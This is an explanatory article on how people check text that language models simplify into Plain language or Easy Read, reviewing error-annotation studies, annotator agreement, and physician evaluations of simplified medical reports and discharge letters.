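# Human oversight of text simplified by language models

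## Text simplification, its readers and its checkers

Text simplification means rewriting a text to make it easier to read without changing its meaning. People have long done this by hand for consent forms, voting guides, letters from public offices and summaries of research. Computational linguists have tried to automate the work since the 1990s, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it fluently at almost no cost. But a fluent version can still omit a condition, add a claim that isn't in the original, or make a term less precise, and the people who depend on it most are poorly equipped to notice these errors. Human oversight means that other people, such as a doctor, an editor or a group of test readers, check the simplified text for them.

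A model simplifies from a prompt, which is an instruction in ordinary words together with the source text, meaning the original. It then produces the new text in small pieces, each one a plausible continuation of the prompt and of the pieces so far. Suppose a housing office has this sentence in a letter:

> Recipients whose monthly income changes by more than 50 euros must notify the office in writing within 14 days; failure to do so may result in repayment of benefits already received.

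A clerk pastes it in and asks for short sentences, everyday words and the same meaning. A good answer would be:

> Does your monthly income change by more than 50 euros? Then write to us within 14 days. If you do not write to us, you may have to pay money back.

The simplified letter keeps the threshold, the written form, the deadline and the "may", but the method does not guarantee this. Generating a likely next piece of text is a different task from comparing a finished letter with its source, and a prompt alone does not ensure that the model makes this comparison.

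Prompts in research systems can be nearly as short. Calleja, Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *Text Adaptation to Plain Language and Easy Read via Automatic Post-Editing Cycles*, published their prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. For the general public, they asked for simple words, short sentences and no jargon. For people with disabilities or reading difficulties, they asked for sentences of fewer than 15 words, a list of difficult words at the end, and phrases like "more than" or "less than" in place of percentages and complicated figures. Replacing figures this way loses some precision even when the model follows the instruction perfectly.

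### Plain language and Easy Read

Those two prompts correspond to two formats. Plain language is clear writing for a broad public. *Plain language* (2023), standard ISO 24495-1 from the International Organization for Standardization, defines it by whether the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand it and use it. Easy Read is a stricter format for people with intellectual disabilities or serious reading difficulties. It is also called Easy-to-Read, Easy Language and, in German, Leichte Sprache.

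The rules differ greatly, at least on paper. The first of two booklets in *Leichte Sprache*, a guide from Germany's labour ministry (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales), calls for one statement per sentence, a new line for every sentence, the same word for the same thing throughout, and pictures. American guidance expresses the gap in school grades. *Beyond Readability Metrics*, by Kumar, Glazko and colleagues, reports that the US federal guidelines for plain language aim at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, while the more targeted Minimum Text Complexity Guidelines set third grade as the ceiling and call for at least 92% of the words to be high-frequency.

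In practice the labels are used more loosely than this. Plain language has no single set of rules, as Monteleone, Smith and Weintraub point out in *Plain Language*, and American disability organisations often use the name for material they write for people with intellectual disabilities. In the Spanish texts that Calleja and colleagues worked with, the Easy Read versions by human adapters averaged 19.6 words a sentence and the plain-language versions 20.0, which is too close to tell the formats apart by sentence length.

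The third difference is validation, meaning how anyone establishes that the text works. Easy Read needs checking by real readers with intellectual disabilities, according to Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *A Human-in/on-the-Loop Framework for Accessible Text Generation*. They cite two sources for this that matter in Europe: the Spanish standard UNE 153101, which covers the validation of Easy Read texts as well as drafting and layout, and the guidelines of Inclusion Europe, an association of people with intellectual disabilities and their families. The German counterpart is DIN SPEC 33429, published in March 2025. DIN's *Empfehlungen für Deutsche Leichte Sprache* (2025) has one clause on comprehension testing by people from the user group and further clauses on who the testers are and what qualifications they need. (Moreno and Martínez list it as a plain-language standard, but it is about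 Leichte Sprache.)

The German document consists of recommendations, so it does not strictly require testing. The guide from Germany's labour ministry, the Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, goes further and says that writers should always have a text tested by two or more people with learning difficulties, the term it uses for this group. ISO also wants evaluation with readers and gives it a separate clause, which is the same in the Australian edition, Standards Australia's *Plain language* (2024). But the ISO guidelines are also only things that authors "should" do, and their readers can be anyone. Testing with target readers, the people for whom the text is made, is therefore part of the Easy Read format, while for plain language it is good practice that many publishers skip. The ministry describes texts in Einfache Sprache, a less strict German format, as mostly untested.

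The test is worth insisting on because following the rules does not ensure that readers understand the text. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Fajardo and others in which common simplification strategies, such as using more frequent words, did not reliably help readers with intellectual disabilities draw inferences from a text. ISO likewise gives readers' success more weight than readability formulas, which programs use to score a text on surface features such as sentence and word length.

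### Omissions, additions and distortions

A checker cannot treat every difference from the source as a mistake, because simplifying a text includes cutting it. In the 2,108 documents that Calleja and colleagues used to train their plain-language system, the originals totalled 832,311 words and the human adaptations 355,637, less than half as many. German writers of Easy Read may leave out unimportant parts, change the order, and add explanations and examples.

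For oversight, an omission is therefore the loss of information the reader needs. If the housing letter is simplified to "Write to us if your monthly income changes by more than 50 euros", the deadline is missing, and someone who writes after a month may owe money. An unsupported addition is a statement that the source text does not contain, such as "You can also call us" when the office accepts only letters. A distortion keeps the information but changes its meaning, as when "you may have to pay money back" becomes "you will have to pay all the money back". ISO rules out all three by telling authors to select accurate content, include nothing false or misleading, and leave out nothing that readers need to know.

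The second booklet of *Leichte Sprache*, from the Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, gives examples of distortion in its chapter on AI programs. In one source sentence, 500 people with severe disabilities had registered as unemployed. In the machine version, there are 500 people with disabilities, and these people have no work. Another output replaced Eingliederungshilfe, the name of a specific benefit, with a phrase about help to live together better with other people. The phrase is easy to read, but a reader who wants to apply for the benefit no longer knows what to ask for.

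The German rules discourage subordinate clauses, the subjunctive and negation, and they recommend "almost 15 thousand" over 14,795. Legal and medical conditions often depend on these constructions and on exact figures, so the writer has to break up each condition and reword it. The ministry allows some exceptions (a prohibition such as not getting a wound wet keeps its "not", in bold), but whoever does the rewriting must still judge when precision matters.

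Additions are also hard to check when the model is allowed to add explanations. If it explains what a benefit is, the explanation is usually absent from the source. Comparing the two texts alone cannot show whether the explanation is right, so someone who knows the subject has to check it.

### Why the reader cannot check

One argument for human checking is that people who need simplified text cannot compare it with the source, which is too long, too technical or written in sentences they cannot follow. Glazko and others documented wrong and ableist conclusions in AI summaries of disability-related material. Kumar and colleagues, citing this work, point out that such errors are particularly hard for disabled users to verify when the original documents are inaccessible.

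When readers have only the simplified text, a wrong sentence looks like a right one. "Within 40 days" is as short and easy to read as "within 14 days". The Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales credits AI programs with correct spelling and with following the rules for words and sentences, so their output often lacks the clumsiness that might put a reader on guard against a careless human draft. In the ministry's example, an Easy Read explanation of an application form leaves out important information, so somebody fills in the form wrongly, the office rejects the application, and the person gets no money. To prevent this, somebody who can read both texts has to compare them before readers rely on the simplified one.

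This argument does not apply equally to all errors. The ministry says that people with learning difficulties cannot find the errors in a text, for instance because they do not know the topic, yet it also tells test readers to speak up when something seems odd. It gives the example of a program that wrote "owls are dangerous" where the source meant that owls are in danger. Many readers would notice an error that absurd from general knowledge, which would be almost no help against a wrong deadline. Some readers also have help. Monteleone and colleagues report that plain language works best for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities when another person helps them read it or answers questions, and that helper may be able to check the original. The argument is weaker still for plain language written for the general public, since many of its readers could check a single figure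 in the source if they had a reason to.

The argument also leaves open who or what should compare the simplified text with the original. It shows that the reader cannot be the final check. It is an empirical question whether software can do the job, and whether a human reviewer, perhaps tired and on the fortieth letter of the day, will do it well.

### The alternative is often nothing

However, Kumar and colleagues write that plain-language versions of complex documents remain rare and take a lot of labour to produce, despite legal mandates and decades of advocacy. Monteleone and colleagues blame a lack of training and the failure of most organisations to set aside staff time. Many people need these versions. The Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales counts roughly 2 million people with learning difficulties in Germany and 6 million who cannot read well. For most documents, the realistic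 alternative to a machine draft is no accessible version at all, and requiring several reviewers for every text may mean fewer texts. People with intellectual disabilities and their families already paste policies into chatbots themselves, with no publisher to check the output.

Whether an unchecked text is better than no text depends on what the reader will do with it. Somebody with no readable version knows that information is missing and may ask for help, whereas somebody with a wrong version has no reason to ask. That seems a strong argument for waiting in the case of a benefits form, but a weak one for a storm warning. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an American disability organisation, opposes any use of generative AI to write plain-language material. Germany's Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs advises against website buttons that translate every page automatically,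 partly because nobody has checked the results and partly because readers then cannot find the pages they need. But it allows urgent, short-lived messages, such as train cancellations, storm warnings and bomb threats, to skip the test with readers. Somebody must still check that the information is correct and complete, and a note under the text must disclose the skipped test and the use of AI. If the text turns out to be needed for longer, test readers check it after all.

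### Three kinds of checker

The ministry's shortcut works because different people check different things. A domain expert, such as a physician for a discharge letter or a policy analyst for a bill, is best placed to notice a wrong dose, a lost exception, or a plausible but false explanation. But this knowledge also makes it harder for experts to judge how difficult a text is, because they easily fill gaps in it without noticing.

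A plain-language editor is trained in writing accessible text and will see that one thing has two names, that a hard word lacks an explanation, or that the deadline is at the bottom of the page. An editor who has the source can also find missing passages and changed numbers. The Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales gives the translator this task for AI drafts. But an editor may not see that two similar legal terms mean different things.

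Only target readers can report whether they understand the text. They can also expose some omissions without seeing the source, by asking for something they would need in order to act, such as where to send the letter. They will not notice a wrong deadline. This is presumably why the ministry wants all errors in an AI draft corrected before the test group receives it, since the group checks whether sentences are clear and may approve a false one. For Easy Read projects in general, the ministry also allows the client to check the content after the readers' test, but the readers must then test the changes again, because a correction can make a text harder to understand. An assistant without learning difficulties supports the group and records the results, but may not change its verdict.

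Calleja and colleagues, whose own system relied on automatic scores, call evaluation by experts or target audiences the optimal option but note its high operational cost. This cost makes it important to decide when people get involved. In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person steers or corrects the text while it is being produced, for example by rejecting a synonym that the model proposes. In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person supervises finished output and intervenes when a rule requires it or a sample reveals a problem. Moreno and Martínez propose a framework that combines the two. An office that simplifies thousands of letters by machine and reads fifty of them is using human-on-the-loop oversight, and errors in the letters it doesn't read can reach the recipients.

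## Studies that label errors in simplified text

The most direct way to find a model's errors is to compare its output with the source and mark them. In these studies, annotators (students, linguists or paid online workers) receive pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the simplified text, and choose which labels from a fixed list of errors apply to each pair. The researchers then report the percentage of sentences that lost a condition or gained an invented fact. These figures are the best evidence on which errors occur, but they depend heavily on the list of labels and the people who apply it.

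### Insertion, deletion and substitution

In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) used only three labels: insertion, deletion and substitution. These roughly match additions, omissions and distortions. For example, changing a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs to a shelter with 200 of each is a substitution. Each label came with a grade: 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a real change that preserves the main idea, 2 for a change that doesn't, and −1 for gibberish. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged every pair of original and simplified text, and the researchers used the majority grade.

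This work predates ChatGPT and examined small models trained on matched pairs of ordinary and simplified sentences. On news sentences, EditNTS, a 2019 system, produced gibberish 27% of the time and deleted the main idea in another 44% of cases. T5, a 2020 model first trained, like today's chatbots, on large amounts of general text, produced gibberish in under 2% of cases and deleted the main idea in 27%. But T5 more often inserted content that changed the main idea, in 7.0% of its sentences compared with 2.7% for EditNTS.

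Devaraj and colleagues had the workers label human simplifications too, which gives a baseline. One source sentence, from a licence, let people add short cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence left out those four words, so the permission seemed to cover the unmodified document too. In the articles that professional editors had rewritten for Newsela, a collection of news stories at several reading levels, 42.9% of the sentences had lost the main idea of their source sentence. But the editors had rewritten whole articles, so information could move to a neighbouring sentence. Sentence-by-sentence labelling counts this as a loss even if a reader of the whole article misses nothing.

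### Errors as sets of facts

*Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) has a longer list of 14 labels in four groups. Fluency errors include broken syntax, repetition and random strings of words. Alignment errors are formatting mistakes, such as leftover tags or a new question that the model adds to its answer. Information errors make the output false or off topic, and simplification errors leave out important content or reword it incorrectly. Annotators can spot most fluency and alignment errors from the output alone, but they usually need the source to find the others.

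To define the information and simplification errors, they treat a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Take an invented sentence from a city's website:

> The travel card, introduced in 2019, gives pensioners free bus travel from 9 a.m.

The source text contains three facts: the card dates from 2019, it gives pensioners free bus travel, and the free travel starts at 9 a.m. Let S be the set of facts in the source, G the set in the output, and I the set of important facts. For somebody planning a bus trip, set I includes the free travel and the starting time but not the year. Set I may also include a fact that the source lacks, such as what a pensioner is.

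Loss of informative content is the set of important source facts missing from the output, or (S ∩ I) ∖ G. If the output is "Pensioners with the travel card can take the bus for free", the set contains only the starting time, and a pensioner who boards at 8 a.m. has to pay. Leaving out 2019 is not an error, because that fact is in S but not in I. Vendeville and colleagues call this summarisation. Explaining "pensioner" is not an error either, because the explanation is in I. They call this clarification.

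The remaining definitions use three more sets: T for facts that are on topic, C for facts that contradict the source, and F for false facts.

| Label | Definition | Example for the travel card | Share of annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | (S ∩ I) ∖ G | No mention of 9 a.m. | 19.56% |
| Out-of-scope generation | G ∖ I | "Buses are better than cars." | 15.72% |
| Faithfulness hallucination | G ∩ T ∩ C | "Pensioners pay half price." | 13.54% |
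| Overgeneralisation | A broader term replaces a narrower one, and the new fact contradicts the source | "All adults travel free." | 11.51% |
| Topic shift | G ∖ T | "Simplifying a text makes it easier to read." | 5.72% |
| Overspecification | A narrower term replaces a broader one, and the new fact contradicts the source | "Pensioners travel free on line 5 only." | 5.11% |
| Factuality hallucination | (G ∩ T ∩ F) ∖ C | "Buses run on rails." | 0.86% |

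The notation makes some problems with the taxonomy easy to see. The written definition of out-of-scope generation covers facts that are new and unimportant, but the formula G ∖ I leaves out "new", so it would also count an output that keeps an unimportant detail from the source, such as the year 2019. An overgeneralised fact contradicts the source by definition, so it is also a faithfulness hallucination. Nearly everything under simplification depends on I, the set of important facts, which the taxonomy leaves open because different audiences need different facts.

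The instructions for annotators also blur two of the labels, because they use the same three sentence pairs to illustrate both overgeneralisation and loss of informative content. In one pair, a sentence about insects "like bees and butterflies" becomes "Insects are vital for pollination." Two annotators could label that pair differently and both be following the instructions, so the difference between 19.56% and 11.51% in the table is less precise than the two decimal places suggest.

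The percentages come from 2,659 annotations by ten annotators. The source sentences came from scientific abstracts, and the simplifications came from systems entered in the 2024 round of SimpleText, an annual competition in simplifying scientific text. All the systems used large language models. Overall, 69.16% of the annotations recorded at least one error.

This total includes fluency errors as minor as stray full stops, and some of the systems were plainly bad, so it doesn't measure how often a good model gets a sentence wrong. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* that 7 of the 36 submissions in 2024 added whole invented sentences for at least half of the inputs. In one example from the competition, the simplified abstract of a paper on enlarging images ended with the statement that the methods help people with mental health problems.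 Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the labelled "errors" may be acceptable in a simplified text. The ranking of the labels by frequency is more informative than the total, and the most common error was the loss of important information.

### How far annotators agree

Vendeville and colleagues also had five annotators label the same 104 instances. They report the result as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

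κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the annotators' observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.45 for alignment errors, 0.38 for fluency errors, 0.34 for whether a sentence was free of errors, 0.26 for simplification errors and 0.02 for information errors.

A kappa of 0.02 means that one annotator's marks were almost no help in predicting another's. All five annotators gave the same answer on 47.3% of the instances, but they would agree about that often if each flagged 14% of sentences at random. Nearly all of that chance agreement would be on sentences that nobody flagged.

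The low agreement must come partly from the overlapping definitions, since an annotator can file an overgeneralised claim under simplification, information or both. Individual annotators also contributed. One gave the same answer only 56% of the time on a few repeated items. Another was perfectly consistent on the repeats but agreed poorly with all four colleagues about which sentences were free of errors (kappa between 0.16 and 0.28), presumably because this person had a different threshold for what counts as an error. The best pair reached a kappa of 0.73 on that question, so higher agreement is possible.

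The pattern was similar in the older study. Devaraj and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same reference points as kappa, and found 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for substitutions. They suspect the last figure is low partly because annotators rarely saw substitutions. Still, it seems easier to agree that something is missing than that a meaning has changed.

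If one reviewer reports no errors in a simplified letter, a second may well find some, even if both are careful. Whether the important information is still there depends on what each reviewer considers important, and two people who have never discussed this will answer differently. An office can make the task easier by deciding beforehand which facts must survive. Reviewers should rarely disagree, for example, about whether the letter still contains the 14-day deadline.

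Annotators tend to agree more when they rate whole texts than when they label errors. In *Document-Level Text Simplification in Estonian Using Large Language Models* (2026), annotators calibrated their scoring together and then rated documents from 1 to 5. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.73 for how well the text kept its meaning and 0.67 for both grammar and simplicity. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 4.75 for meaning, but an editor can't tell from that score which sentences need correcting.

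### GPT-4 and an older model under the same labels

In *An In-depth Evaluation of GPT-4 in Sentence Simplification*, Wu and Arase (2024) had three graduate students, all advanced learners of English, label 1,800 sentence pairs and then discuss their disagreements until they reached consensus. The discussions took eight sessions of about three hours each, or about 48 seconds per pair, in addition to the time spent labelling. At that pace, a panel would need more than 13 hours of discussion to agree on labels for fifty letters of twenty sentences each.

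Half of the outputs came from GPT-4, in its version of June 2023, and half from Control-T5, a descendant of the T5 model. Each simplified the same 900 sentences from Wikipedia and news articles. GPT-4 made at least one error in 182 outputs and Control-T5 in 329. The types of error differed even more:

| Error | GPT-4 | Control-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or structure harder than in the source | 108 | 19 |
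| Altered meaning | 83 | 191 |
| Pronoun or vague phrase in place of an important name | 14 | 104 |
| Incorrect or unrelated information | 10 | 43 |
| Repetition | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 215 | 364 |

Half of GPT-4's errors were failures to simplify. For example, it changed "the only female entertainer allowed to perform" into "the sole woman performer permitted", which is harder to read but equally accurate. Outside this category, GPT-4 made 107 errors and Control-T5 made 345, so the newer model made less than a third as many content errors.

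However, the list has no label for omissions. A dropped condition could count as altered meaning if it changed the sense enough, or go uncounted. The annotators also rated how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 1 to 3, and these ratings reflect omissions that the labels can miss. GPT-4 averaged about 2.9 on the two sets of Wikipedia sentences but 2.66 on the news sentences, for which the prompt emphasised deletion. The human versions of those news sentences averaged only 1.67, evidently because the editors cut much more than GPT-4 did.

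### German studies of ChatGPT

Simplifying a whole article is harder than simplifying single sentences from Wikipedia. In *Kann ChatGPT komplexe wissenschaftsjournalistische Texte verständlich machen?* (Hohenwalde, Wahl and Lehmkuhl, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo rewrote 20 news articles from the magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* in Einfache Sprache. Two coders checked all the texts together and found an average of 8.65 errors per text, of which 1.25 were errors of grammar or sentence structure and 7.4 were errors of meaning. The simplified articles averaged 2,140 characters, so there was one error of meaning about every 290 characters, or roughly every three or four short sentences.

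Most of the shifts in meaning were overgeneralisations. For example, a statement about other AI applications became one about "many other computer programs". The model also made additions. In simplifying an article on soil, it added that healthy soil gives people clean water, though the original did not discuss drinking water. The prompts had instructed the model to add information and examples where needed, so some of these changes may come from following instructions badly rather than ignoring them.

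The Karlsruhe researchers used a chain of prompts that applied rules for the text, then for sentences, then for words, and ended with a round of corrections. Later steps in a chain don't necessarily repair errors from earlier ones. In *Translate or Simplify First* (2026), a study of simplification across English and French, GPT-4o mini received a flawed intermediate text together with the original. It restored some lost details but reproduced all seven errors carried over from the first step.

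In *Evaluation of Machine Translation Errors in German Plain Language Texts* (2025), Ahrens, Deilen and colleagues adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme that translators use. Its labels cover terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions and suitability for the audience. They applied it to health articles from the magazine *Apotheken Umschau* that ChatGPT-4o and SUMM AI, a German program built for simplification, had rewritten in Einfache Sprache. ChatGPT made 44.67 accuracy errors per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and SUMM AI made 9.42.

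Some of that gap comes from dividing errors by text length. ChatGPT's texts averaged 418 words and SUMM AI's 1,225, so the difference per article is smaller, with roughly 19 accuracy errors for ChatGPT and 12 for SUMM AI. Cutting a text increases the number of omissions and also reduces the word count used to calculate the error rate. Separate teams also annotated the two systems, which Ahrens and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. The comparison supports the claim that a specialised program was more accurate here, though probably not almost five times more accurate.

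The study's examples show that a small change in wording can cause a real error. In one source text, the phase of life in which hot flushes are common lasts 7.4 years on average, but in ChatGPT's version the hot flushes themselves last about 7.4 years. Advice to keep a hot brew away from children became advice that children should not do this alone. The annotators were trained linguists, and a second annotator checked each text after the first. The second check found further errors, so even a specialist working from a detailed list misses some.

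The German scheme also treats some missing information as an error when the French taxonomy does not. If a text names several kinds of bacteria without explaining the differences, Ahrens and colleagues record a missing addition, which is an accuracy error. Vendeville and colleagues treat an important fact that is absent from both the source and the output as only a potential clarification. The same output can therefore have an error under one scheme and none under the other, so error rates from different studies are not comparable without checking how each study defines its labels.

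### When every word is defensible

An annotator who compares words and facts can miss a change in a sentence's purpose. In *The Accessibility Illusion*, a post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Thakur describes testing GPT-4 on ten reviewers' comments about finance papers. Thakur, who has a background in finance and trains researchers and editors, used one general plain-language prompt and one that mentioned cognitive accessibility, and ran each twice.

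One reviewer recommended a difference-in-differences approach to explain the timing and size of market reactions to central bank announcements. This method estimates an event's effect by comparing the change in a group it affected with the change in a group it did not. GPT-4's simplified comment was about "how fast and how strongly the market reacts", which turned a causal question into a descriptive one. An author who followed it could measure the reaction without doing what the reviewer had asked.

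A check for contradictions would find nothing false in that phrase, because the original comment mentioned both the speed and the strength of the market's reaction. The error is a loss of informative content, but only a reviewer who knows why economists use the method would count its purpose among the important facts. Cruder changes replaced "endogeneity", a statistical problem that can make a cause look stronger or weaker than it is, with "hidden effects", and "bounded rationality" with "limited thinking ability". The outputs also varied between runs. One kept the term "sensitivity analysis" without explaining it, and another changed it to "double-checking your methods".

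Thakur gives no error counts, and one person selected the comments and judged the results, so the test cannot establish how often such shifts happen. A reader of the post objected that the purpose of simplifying is to lose detail, which is fair for many texts, but the detail lost here was the reviewer's request. The accessibility prompt did not reliably help either.

### What newer models still get wrong

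Across these studies, the errors become harder to see. T5 produced almost no gibberish, and GPT-4 replaced far fewer names with vague pronouns than Control-T5 did. Comparisons are reliable only within a study, where the texts and labels stay the same, but each study shows the same trend. The remaining errors occur in fluent text where something has been added, left out or slightly changed.

Unsupported additions have been a persistent error. In *Translate or Simplify First*, annotators found 23 errors in texts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the first ChatGPT generation, had produced with a single direct prompt, and 14 of them were unsupported additions. The annotators compared the output with a human simplification rather than with the source, so they may have missed other errors. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) covers a related task, in which four language models clarified citizens' contributions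 to public consultations. Added analysis or conclusions made up 72% of the errors, even though the prompt prohibited additions. This is serious because the model may attribute to citizens a justification they never gave for their opinion.

Error labels have shifted towards content added to the source text. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (Condrey, 2026) lists the five error types in that year's competition: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. None covers omissions, so a program trained only on these labels could fail to flag the missing starting time in the travel-card text.

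Error labelling also lags behind the models. The newest general-purpose model in the labelling studies above is GPT-4o, from 2024, and labelled simplifications by models released in 2026 are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from a different task in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (August 2026), where models and medical experts answered the same questions about 24 research papers on a virus and breast cancer. The researchers compared 75 written answers from each model with the combined answers of three experts, and checked anything extra in the models' answers against the paper.

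GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, produced no fabricated or distorted statements in these answers. Of the smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 2 and GPT-5 Nano produced 7. But GPT-5 had 67 omissions and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 68, about as many as the smaller models. The researchers counted an omission whenever a model left out something the experts had mentioned, and many omissions were minor. The models also made points that the papers supported and the experts had left out, so the omissions partly reflect a difference in focus.

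Rewriting a paper in short words differs from answering questions about it, because every sentence gives the model a new chance to be imprecise. Still, if the pattern carries over, reviewers of text from strong models should spend less of their time looking for false statements and more looking for omissions. Omissions leave nothing in the output to notice, so reviewers can find them only by starting from the source and checking whether the output includes each important fact.

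### Severity is not harm

None of these counts measures whether an error harms a reader. The grades used by Devaraj and colleagues come closest, but they measure how far the simplified text departs from the main idea. A wrong deadline in the housing letter leaves the main idea intact, so it could pass as grade 1 even though it may harm the recipient. A grade 2 deletion in one of their news examples seems unlikely to hurt anyone. The simplified sentence drops a creative director's remark about the price of making sausage and keeps only the fact that the company has projects in China and elsewhere in Asia.

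Hohenwalde and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 8.65 errors per text are linguistic subtleties, and that it is not yet known whether they cause misunderstandings. Ahrens and colleagues had not yet graded the severity of errors. A physician's grade would be better informed than a linguist's, but it would still be a prediction about what patients will do. Ahrens and colleagues rule out the obvious next step, testing the texts on readers, as unethical for health information because the errors could be dangerous.

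## Expert reviews of simplified medical documents

Physicians have judged simplified text in dozens of studies, many of them on radiology reports. They usually read the original alongside the simplified version, then rate their agreement with statements such as "this text is factually correct" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). This takes less work than labelling every sentence, but, as with the document ratings in the Estonian study, a score of 4 doesn't show which sentences are wrong.

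In an early study, *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow*, Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) asked 15 radiologists to assess reports that ChatGPT had simplified. Most agreed that the texts were correct, complete and not potentially harmful, but the radiologists also found incorrect statements, omissions of key findings and passages that might harm a patient.

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) repeats this pattern on a larger scale. It pooled 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports, and nearly all the studies used OpenAI's models. Clinicians gave the reports an average of 4.45 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy (4.77) than GPT-3.5 (4.09). Clinicians gave lower scores for whether a report was free of potential harm (3.79) and fit to release to the patient (3.93). Only a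 few studies asked about harm and release, so the gap is uncertain, but it makes sense because a report can be almost entirely accurate and still contain a sentence that a patient shouldn't read unprepared.

Physicians who have to release a text may also be stricter than physicians who only rate it. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 80% of the drafts needed substantial editing to remove speculative or overconfident statements. Other studies in the review reported only minor edits.

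### Discharge letters, sentence by sentence

A discharge letter is riskier to simplify than a scan report, because it tells patients which drugs to take, what to avoid and when to come back. In *What's Going On With Me* (2025), Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Wu and Arase had tried on single sentences. Two clinicians wrote three fictional discharge letters in German, for patients with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. The model rewrote each one five times as a letter to the patient, and the same clinicians rated every sentence of the 15 results.

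Apart from fixed headings, the patient letters contained 860 sentences. The clinicians judged 756 medically correct and 31 incorrect. The published error rate of 3.9% (31 of 787) excludes the other 73, which were presumably sentences without a medical claim to judge, such as "In plain language, your hospital stay can be summarized as follows". Including them would lower the rate only to 3.6%.

The origin of a sentence mattered more. In 207 sentences, GPT-4 added information that was not in the discharge letter. Many of these additions were useful, such as an explanation of what happens in a kidney biopsy, but 22 of the 31 incorrect sentences contained such additions. The clinicians judged 204 of the 207 sentences and found about 11% of them incorrect, compared with 1.5% of the rest (9 of 583). A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the sentences that have no counterpart in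 the source.

The errors had no common pattern. Some sentences were imprecise or incomplete, and others rested on wrong assumptions. One letter gave the normal level of HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent weeks, as below 6%, when the correct limit is 5.7%. A more worrying error involved an ultrasound scan that showed no sign of a mass in the pancreas. GPT-4 told the patient that the doctors had checked whether the pancreas "has any issues, which it does not", but the scan had only ruled out malignant disease. A patient who later develops pancreatic pain could mistakenly tell another doctor that the hospital had found the organ healthy.

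### A warning the patient may not recognise

To find omissions, Eisinger and colleagues used a list of 72 things the patients needed to know for their safety. The list paired each instruction with its reason. Most of the patient letters covered 56 items in full and 5 in part, and omitted the other 11. No letter covered everything on its list. Nine of the 11 missing items were reasons, and six of the 11 concerned preventing complications.

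One pair from the kidney disease letter shows how a warning can survive simplification and still fail. The patient should avoid NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen, because they can damage the kidneys. The best version named ibuprofen, told the patient to avoid it and explained that it can impair the kidneys. Another version was:

> It is important for you to avoid anti-inflammatory pain medications.

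The clinicians gave this sentence one point out of two. It would pass a check for accuracy and is short and easy to read, but a patient could agree with the warning and still take ibuprofen the same evening. Pharmacies in many countries sell ibuprofen without a prescription, and many people think of it as a headache tablet. One letter also weakened the reason for the warning, stating only that the painkillers taken so far "may have also strained your kidneys". A patient could take this to mean that the danger is over.

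A physician who skims the letter could fill in the missing name without noticing, but the clinicians caught the gap because the name was on their list. They also used the list to catch a missing dose. The diabetes patient was supposed to take 20 mg of atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, but one version said only to take one tablet every morning. Atorvastatin tablets come in several strengths, so a patient with an old box at home could take the wrong amount.

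### Whole documents or one section at a time

In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, Rust, Frings and colleagues (2025) used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to simplify 20 real, anonymised German discharge summaries for heart patients from nine hospitals. They simplified each summary twice, first by entering the whole document in one prompt, then by entering its four sections (diagnoses, hospital stay, medication and recommendations) one after another in the same chat. Twelve physicians in internal medicine or cardiology judged the results. Three of them rated each text, giving 60 ratings for each method.

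| Physicians agreed that the text was | Whole document | Section by section |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Understandable for patients | 88% | 97% |

A plausible reason why splitting the document protects completeness is that a model writing a single answer for the whole document can drop a detail from one section while it deals with another. When it receives only the medication list, it has little else to write about. Its earlier answers also remain in the chat as examples of how thoroughly to treat the next section. Dosages were missing only from texts made with the whole-document prompt, which supports this explanation.

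However, the texts also differed greatly in length. The originals had a median of 287 words, the whole-document versions 381.5 and the section-by-section versions 866. The improvement may therefore come from the extra words rather than the splitting, and only a test that held length constant could separate the two. The physicians also worried that patients would find long summaries challenging. The additional sentences might also explain why the section-by-section versions scored slightly lower for correctness (48 favourable ratings against 51).

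In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, radiologists compared short summaries of cancer imaging reports with full-length simplifications. For the lung cancer reports, they rated the summaries higher for both correctness and completeness.

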